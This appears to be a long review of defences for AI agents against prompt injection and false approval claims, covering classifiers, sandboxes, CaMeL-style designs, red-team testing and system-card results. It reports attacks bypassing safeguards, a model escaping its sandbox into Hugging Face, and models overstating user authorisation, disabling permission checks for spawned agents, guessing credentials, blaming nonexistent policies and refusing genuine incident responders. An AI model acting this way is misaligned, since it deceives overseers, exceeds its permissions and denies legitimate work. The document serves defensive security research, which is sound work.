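With auto mode on, none of the 720 planted-text attacks in the Trajectory Labs test succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. But these models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode too, so the test could show little about what the classifier added. Automatic review made a clearer difference in OpenAI's Codex, where it cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

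Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past auto mode about 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs tested a fixed set of attacks, while Rehberger looked for a weakness in this particular defence. Nasr and colleagues found a similar gap for older defences.

The classifier seems to disrupt legitimate work very little, because mistaken blocks are rare and the agent can usually continue another way. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is useful. That figure alone can't show that the classifier stopped anything dangerous, because at its false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 actions would have a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block.

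### Approval by habit

Auto mode looks much better when compared with a person who approves almost everything. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, the classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed.

Combining the two checks would have added little. The classifier alone blocked 937 commands (89.0%), and a system that required approval from both would have blocked 943 (89.6%). If the testers had caught the classifier's 116 misses at their usual rate of 13.6%, they would have stopped about 16. They stopped six, so the two checks tended to miss the same commands, and treating them as independent would have overstated the benefit of combining them.

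Habit also affects how people configure their tools. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that automatically approved shell commands, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste more than safety, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few meaningful questions than to many small ones.

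Among live sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

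Who approves the deletion matters, as well as how carefully they do it. If the harness sends the approval request to the clerk, the clerk is only confirming their own false claim, so the request would have to go to the director.

### Permission rules and sandboxes

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the security settings built into six coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. All six ran the same model, GLM-5.2, on legitimate programming tasks with misleading instructions planted in the surrounding files and services. The researchers switched one setting on or off at a time and used fixed programs to check for harmful effects and completed work. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of checks that found harm and in the share that found the work done correctly.

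| Setting switched on | Harmful effects | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only listed commands | −48.1 | −1.5 |
| Block listed commands | −40.4 | +5.2 |
| Restrict file locations | −48.1 | +0.3 |
| Restrict external tools | −28.1 | +0.5 |
| Cut off the network | −56.3 | −24.5 |
| Read-only mode | −7.5 | −34.0 |

Zhu and colleagues used different tasks for each setting, so comparing the rows does not show which setting works best. For example, read-only mode shows only a small fall, but on its tasks only 8.3% of checks had found harm to begin with.

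The first four settings greatly reduced harm with almost no disruption to the legitimate work, because the agents could finish their tasks without the forbidden actions. Blocking dangerous commands improved the work, partly because successful attacks had put secret keys into reports the agents had to deliver. The last two settings, which are the kind of limit a sandbox imposes, removed abilities that the tasks needed. Cutting off the network reduced harmful effects from 57.1% to 0.8% but caused 162 more checks of the legitimate work to fail, 161 of them in steps that required the network.

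Reviewing individual actions also had a large effect. When the harness skipped this review, harmful effects rose from 29.2% to 95.6%, while completed work rose from 77.1% to 95.4%. The reviewer was another AI model, so the result does not measure how well people review.

Many operators may not have these protections switched on. Zhu and colleagues confirmed 205 cases across 40 coding agents in which a product included a particular mechanism, and in 109 of them the user had to enable it. The benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, none of which came from the user, so it did not test a clerk who lies to the agent.

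Anthropic notes that someone has to configure a sandbox for each new ability, and that any tool needing the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A sandbox also can't prevent misuse of a channel it permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows email, a hijacked agent can still send out private data in a plausible message. Likewise, a sandbox that lets the office agent delete duplicates from the database would also let it delete record 4417.

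### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025 to keep planted text from determining which actions an agent takes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explain how it works.

Suppose the clerk honestly asks the agent to remove a duplicate record, but a supplier's notes now contain the false approval, which calls for deleting a competitor's record. A privileged model receives the clerk's request and descriptions of the tools, but never the records. It writes a short program that looks up the supplier, compares the records and deletes the duplicate. A quarantined model reads the records and extracts details such as a record number, but it has no tools. The notes may cause it to return the wrong number, but they cannot add another deletion to the program.

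An interpreter then runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it applies rules the operator has written as code. One rule might block the deletion of any record whose number came from text that a supplier can edit. Separating the two models already protects the choice of actions, and these rules extend that protection to the data the actions use.

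*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compares CaMeL with several alternatives on 15 open models, 13 of which have 12 billion parameters or fewer. The alternatives include the paper's own design, also called CapLite, and Progent, which checks each call against a policy. In this test, the agent's own model wrote that policy. The attack rates come from 13,935 runs per defence.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success | Tokens per run |
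|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 16.66% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 4.85% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0.00% | 17,100 |

CaMeL allowed only 20 successful attacks but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. The models often failed to write a program that would run, and one failed in 68% of runs. Progent let agents complete more tasks, but its model-written policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. The policies were also too strict, blocking at least a quarter of the attempted calls that would have changed something.

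In CapLite, ordinary code, not the model, derives the policy from the tool descriptions. The agent must commit to every change it will make before it reads any tool result. It can then change only a record, recipient or amount that the user has named or confirms. This prevents a supplier's note from redirecting the deletion, but it wouldn't stop the lying clerk, because he named record 4417 himself. Xu and colleagues explicitly assume an honest user, as do Nikolaou and colleagues for CaMeL.

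Other tests also found that CaMeL protected agents well but made them much less useful. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Progent let 24 attacks succeed and completed 59 tasks. In *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%, but a utility score of only 27.5%.

CaMeL may interfere less with useful work as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models in systems where one agent delegates work to others, and their extended version of CaMeL only modestly reduced the useful work done by the strongest models. Ilia Shumailov, who helped design CaMeL, co-wrote the paper, but it also reports a serious weakness in the original design. If one protected agent summarises a poisoned record and passes the summary to another as an instruction, the second agent treats the attacker's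 words as a trusted request. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% when the extended version also tracked untrusted text between agents.

*INFUSE* provides the main evidence against these defences. It adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to command-line agents and tested each on five models. Nine of the ten results were statistically indistinguishable from having no defence, and Progent cut useful work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models where useful work was measured. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, but operators also have to adapt published designs to their own tools and may lose protection in the process.

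There is little evidence on how well these designs resist adaptive attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that an attack written to beat Progent did no better on average than a standard one. But its researchers tested only one handmade attack on one weak model, and warn that the low success rate may reflect a poor attack as much as a good defence.

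### Harm from permitted actions

Enforced rules have to be written before the agent meets the situations they cover. If the office's rules mention deletion but not editing, an agent could blank out every field of record 4417 without breaking a rule. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that coding agents could sometimes reach a forbidden result through a command or tool that the rules allowed.

Rules that apply to one call at a time also can't easily enforce requirements about a whole run. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket resolved or passed on before an agent finishes. No single call breaks this rule, so it is hard to express naturally in CaMeL's checks. Their extension, CaMeLoT, maps every path the agent's program could take and tests these paths against rules about the whole run before the agent uses any tool. If a path breaks a rule,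 the agent receives that path as feedback and can revise the program. The check rejects some safe programs because it treats loops cautiously, and it can only enforce rules that someone has thought of.

### Refusing the wrong people

Guardrails can do harm by blocking legitimate work. OpenAI removed an unreleased model's guardrails to test its hacking ability. During the test, in July 2026, the model escaped its sandbox and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. When Hugging Face's staff asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, the models refused. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the logs contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the guardrails "could not tell an incident responder from an attacker".

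Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* reports that the staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run themselves, and that the switch delayed their response. Talos argues that attackers avoid this delay because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. In its September 2026 newsletter, Talos advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse and to consider a fallback model under their own control.

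This is a single incident, and Talos does not say how long the delay lasted or how often defenders meet such refusals. But the case fits Talos's analysis of attackers' logs, where false claims of ownership often overcame refusals. In both, the model had to infer a person's rights from text, and it helped some attackers while refusing genuine defenders. A provider that verified security teams in advance could base its decision on their identity. A company that moves to a less restricted model gives up one layer of defence and depends more on its own permission rules and sandboxes.

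Safety instructions can also lead agents to give false reasons for a failure. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave 30 harmless office requests to four older models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta. The tools returned empty or damaged data without reporting an error. With a neutral prompt, the agents blamed a nonexistent privacy or security rule in one of 396 valid runs (0.25%). After Singh added a short instruction to prioritise privacy and data security, they did so in 15 of 380 (3.95%). Nine of the 15 cases involved medical records.

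The increase is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure lost work, since the broken tools could not have answered the requests anyway. The harm is that an operator sees what looks like a proper refusal and doesn't repair the tool. A far more common error was to treat the empty or damaged data as a real result, for example by reporting that a customer had no transactions. This happened in 56.6% of the answers with the neutral prompt.

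Singh suggests flagging any answer that cites a policy after a tool has returned empty or damaged data. In the neutral runs, this check raised no false alarms, but it missed the one false explanation, which used none of the words on the check's search list.

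## Testing and hardening before release

If a false claim of approval gets an agent to delete records, the developer can add an instruction that will probably block that claim. But the agent may still accept the claim when it is worded differently, or it may start refusing people who really have approval. Developers have to test for both problems before release.

### From a finding to a fix

Suppose testers find that the office agent deletes supplier record 4417 after the clerk falsely says the director has approved it. They first reproduce the failure on a copy of the database with only made-up records. They repeat the request many times, because the agent's behaviour varies from run to run, and log every tool call and check.

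The log shows which layers failed. In this case, the model accepted the clerk's claim that he had approval, the harness had no rule about approvals, and the confirmation prompt went to the clerk himself. Only the harness could have checked the claim, by comparing it with a list of recorded approvals.

The team tries two repairs separately. One adds stricter wording to the system prompt, and the other makes the harness look up the approval before any deletion. The numbers in this table are invented. The first three rows count runs in which the agent deleted the record, and the last row counts honest requests it completed.

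| Test | Original agent | Stricter instructions | Approval lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| False approval, original wording | 18 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| False approval, reworded or translated | 66 of 200 | 38 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Other false stories | 27 of 100 | 22 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Genuine approvals | 97 of 100 | 79 of 100 | 92 of 100 |

The stricter instructions cut deletions from 36% to 2% on the original wording, but only from 33% to 19% on the reworded and translated versions. Testing only the original wording would have made the problem seem solved. With the stricter instructions, the agent also completed 18 fewer of the honest requests. The lookup stopped every false claim, but it also blocked five honest requests that the director had approved by phone, because nobody had recorded the approvals. The company can fix that by making approvals easier to record.

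New testers who know how the lookup works then attack the repaired agent in any way they like. Suppose that in 9 of 60 attempts they get it to empty every field of record 4417 with the editing tool, which the lookup does not cover. The team extends the lookup to edits that remove a supplier's details and reruns all the tests.

The number of tests also matters. If all n attack attempts fail, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above roughly 3/n. For 200 attempts, that is 1.5%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. To rule out rates above 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

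They can also read the lookup's code to confirm that the clerk's words do not affect its result, but tests are most of the evidence they have for a repair that relies on the model's judgement.

### Repairs in practice

OpenAI made this kind of repair shortly before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, its latest flagship model. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), outside testers received access on 26 October and reported their first findings four days later. OpenAI gave them several versions of the model with different safeguards. With the separate biology classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test, and released the model on 17 November.

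Every version with full production safeguards had refused from the start, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem. The classifiers had hidden a weakness in the model itself, which would have mattered once someone got past them. The case is good evidence for testing each layer separately, although it concerns biology rather than tool-call hijacking.

Some failures start in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the developer's report on the models' abilities and safety tests published at release, reports that some training environments for computer use had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials. Related misbehaviour appeared in environments Anthropic had kept out of training. The company checked every computer-use environment and removed the faulty ones from future training runs, which mainly helps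 later models.

### What developers publish

Fable 5.1, the public version, is the same model as Mythos 5.1 but has extra filters for biology and cybersecurity. When a filter blocks a request, an older model answers instead, usually Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released version 5.2, but the September card for 5.1 has unusually detailed results for agents.

The table shows how often planted text hijacked Fable 5.1. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that had 200 attempts at each scenario. In the browser test, there were 10 attempts at each scenario. Each result gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

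| Test | Attempts | Extra protection off | Extra protection on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 8,000 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 8,000 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 2,800 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 1,100 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

The extra protection was a filter that checks tool results for planted instructions. In the browser test, the protection also included auto mode's check on the agent's actions.

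Against the stronger coding attacker, the filter cut successful attempts by more than three quarters, but the attacker had 200 tries, so the number of broken scenarios fell only from 38 to 36. Anthropic considers this test far more permissive than real conditions, because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios and real attackers seldom know their target so well or get so many attempts. The success rates are therefore probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, but they show that the filter can't be the only defence.

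Most of these coding failures came from the older model, Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, the cybersecurity filter, which was meant to prevent misuse, passed about 64% of requests to this more easily hijacked model. Every successful attack happened there, which implies that roughly nine in ten of those requests ended in a hijacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself ended in one.

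But the two groups of requests probably differed, since the filter forwards the requests that look most like hacking. The zero therefore does not prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks that worked on Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

Anthropic also tested direct requests for harm, without its production safeguards. In Claude Code, the model received 61 malicious requests ten times each and refused 90.3% of the time, so it did not refuse in about 59 of the 610 runs. It helped with 98.4% of 61 permitted security tasks. When it could operate a computer, it refused 85.71% of 112 harmful tasks, compared with 93.75% for Claude Opus 5. It was also somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify, which is the weakness the clerk exploits.

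In one text-based test of role-play, a user asked for a scene in a novel involving a deceptive phone call about polling locations. The model responded well by engaging with the scene but leaving out the script of the call, because the script would work just as well outside the novel. An agent could likewise help with a story while declining to use its tools to carry out the harmful action in it.

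When Anthropic's staff used the model, it sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorised. In a few other cases, it started other agents with permission checks disabled. Together, these cases made up fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses, but a company with many busy agents could reach 10,000 responses quickly.

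A model can also become more useful and less cautious at the same time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that of the models tested, Opus 5.5 helped with permitted security tasks most often and refused malicious requests least often. These tests again excluded the production safeguards, so the finished product may refuse more often.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of planted text, fixed and multi-turn jailbreaks, and harmful requests to agents. Other tests check whether the model respects warnings and the decisions of an automatic reviewer. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research ran outside evaluations. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful agent requests, such as fraud, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also gave safer responses, with fewer unnecessary refusals, on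 difficult prompts from real use and human red teaming. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning to its alignment results that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

A single benchmark can give different results for the same model. In earlier results from Gray Swan's benchmark of planted-text attacks, Claude Opus 5 had a failure rate of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. In the September card, the rates are 0.4% and 4.8%. The increase doesn't necessarily mean Opus 5 became weaker, because the newer results include nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

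On this newer version, Fable 5.1 failed 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts, and most others failed 24% to 53% of the time. Gaps this large probably reflect a real difference in resistance, but the test conditions differed. The Claude models ran without their dedicated protection against planted text, but their other filters passed some requests to older models. As far as Anthropic knows, Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

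The choice of attacks can also favour one model over another. Competition participants tailor attacks to the models they face, so those models tend to do worse when a benchmark reuses the attacks. Anthropic now leaves such models out of its comparison. For its browser test, testers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then ran them on newer models, which may do well partly because nobody adapted the attacks to them.

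Test settings can also be wrong. Gray Swan found that some runs in earlier cards were labelled as having no step-by-step reasoning but had used it. OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol compares two of its own models, so it cannot show how either would do on Anthropic's tests.

### Shared tests and official guidance

Shared tests can remove some of these differences. Gray Swan built its benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers, using attacks from its public competitions. The UK institute also tests individual models, and it evaluated GPT-6 Astra's alignment and how easily people can monitor the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the institute's testing among the topics of Anthropic's latest card. Government institutes are useful because they sell neither models nor security products, unlike most organisations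 that publish attack rates.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists the ten main risks for agent applications. The list begins with hijacked goals and misused tools, and also covers abuse of identities and privileges. A team can use it to check that its tests include each kind of failure, but still has to run the tests to find out how often a particular agent fails.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a platform for testing agents in more than 50 simulated environments modelled on products such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Testers can reset an environment to an exact earlier state, which makes it easier to reproduce a failure without touching real accounts. The benchmark has 6,682 tasks, of which 3,876 are attacks and the rest are legitimate work. Fixed checks examine the final state of the environment, for example to see whether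 an unauthorised payment went through.

OpenClaw, an agent running on the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was the most vulnerable to direct requests, with an attack success rate of 59.6%. Google's agent toolkit was the most vulnerable to planted instructions, at 55.7%. Claude Code resisted best, but attacks still succeeded about 25% of the time. An automated attacker first refined these attacks against a stand-in agent, and people then reviewed them, so the rates are for attacks already selected for effectiveness.

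In one task, a forged email thread implied that the user had approved releasing some data. The agent inferred consent and sent confidential records to the attacker. Checking the request against recorded approvals would help here too.

Chen and colleagues found that protective instructions reduced attacks but were not enough, and they recommend adding controls in the harness. They also found that agents followed planted instructions more often when these appeared in tool descriptions or skills (stored instructions for particular jobs) than when they appeared in the environment, such as in an email. Operators should therefore examine add-ons before installing them, as well as filter incoming messages.

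Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits often carried out a harmful action and then refused it. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that requests several tool calls at once may not consider the consequences of each. If so, having the harness run calls one at a time could close part of the say-do gap, but developers would need to test this.

### Release decisions tied to safeguards

Test results have the most influence when a developer is willing to delay or limit a release because of them. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its cybersecurity abilities. According to Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026), the model had helped find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, some up to 20 years old.

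Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a compromise made two months later. On 9 June, the company released Fable 5 to everyone, with filters that passed requests on some topics to Opus 4.8. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic set the filters cautiously, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

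The filters soon needed repair. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls, and that both models were back with new safeguards by 1 July. A new classifier blocked the jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases. This was a fast response to a known weakness, but the figure is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks other techniques, and repeated attempts would soon succeed even with a failure rate just under 1%.

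Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity. It also planned to give a group of testers first access to the most advanced cyber abilities. Based on tests it ran after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI believes the production safeguards it already had would have prevented that incident.

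Anthropic kept its two levels of access in November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Like the approval lookup, checking an organisation's identity in advance means the decision no longer depends on what someone claims in a conversation. The check does not establish that a verified organisation has permission to test a particular system.

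On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Outsiders will find it hard to judge when the filters have improved enough unless Anthropic names a test and a required result. Mowshowitz raises a similar objection to the company's biological risk thresholds. He thinks the company usually decides well, but wants to know what score would have led to a different decision.

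These restrictions mostly address misuse by the person who runs the agent. A filter that blocks hacking requests will not stop the clerk, whose request to delete a supplier record looks like ordinary office work. A company that deploys a carefully released model still has to test its own tools and permissions.

This is especially true of open models, whose developers cannot withdraw them after release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that attackers could retrain such a model to bypass its refusals. OpenAI therefore retrained the larger model for harmful uses before release, and concluded that even the retrained version did not reach the company's threshold for high capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The card also warns that some companies will need to add safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's hosted products. That warning seems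 justified, because gpt-oss-120b had the highest rate of rule-breaking in *Unfinished-Bench*, though no attacker was involved.

### How much to publish about an attack

Researchers who find a successful attack have to decide how much of it to publish. Full details help other operators test their own agents and let outsiders check a developer's repair. For example, people outside Anthropic need access to a technique to confirm that the company's classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases. Publication can also put pressure on companies that ignore private reports, as several browser makers apparently did with LayerX's.

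The main argument against publishing is that attackers can reuse the details. In the 2026 competition, attacks that worked on the strongest model often worked on weaker ones, so publishing one could endanger many operators outside the original test. A patch for ordinary software usually stops a published attack on every updated copy, but a model's tendency to believe false claims may have no complete fix, so a published attack that exploits it could remain useful for much longer.

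Both arguments apply to the release of Fable 5. Anthropic's public bug bounty had drawn about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, according to AlphaSignal's *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*. About a day after the release on 9 June, a person known as Pliny the Liberator posted what he described as the model's full system prompt. The next day he posted a jailbreak thread, with screenshots of the model complying with high-risk tasks. If the screenshots are genuine, weaknesses remained even after a very large number of attempts before release. But posting them publicly also informed attackers before Anthropic had time to respond.

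Private disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the developer first and publishes after a repair or an agreed period. SecureBio reported the missing refusals to OpenAI in October and described them publicly on 2 December, when the updated model was already in use. This works well when the developer responds, but the finder needs a deadline in case it doesn't. Otherwise, the weakness may stay secret and unrepaired.

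Private disclosure also means the public has to rely on the developer's account of the repair. A government institute could keep the working attack and rerun it on the repaired system, which would check the repair independently without making the attack public. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute seem well placed to do this, since they already help build tests from real attacks.

Sharing much of what defenders need to know carries little risk. They can use the type of claim, the number of attempts, the layer that failed and the repair without seeing the exact words of the attack. The attackers in the Talos logs mostly claimed to own their targets, so a warning that such claims work helps operators and teaches attackers almost nothing.

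Chen and colleagues have made their test platform, DTap, open source, so a small company can test its agent before release, but an attacker can also practise on the same simulated services unnoticed. Defenders probably gain more from open test platforms, because many would otherwise have no realistic place to test, while attackers can already practise on their own copies of the real agents.
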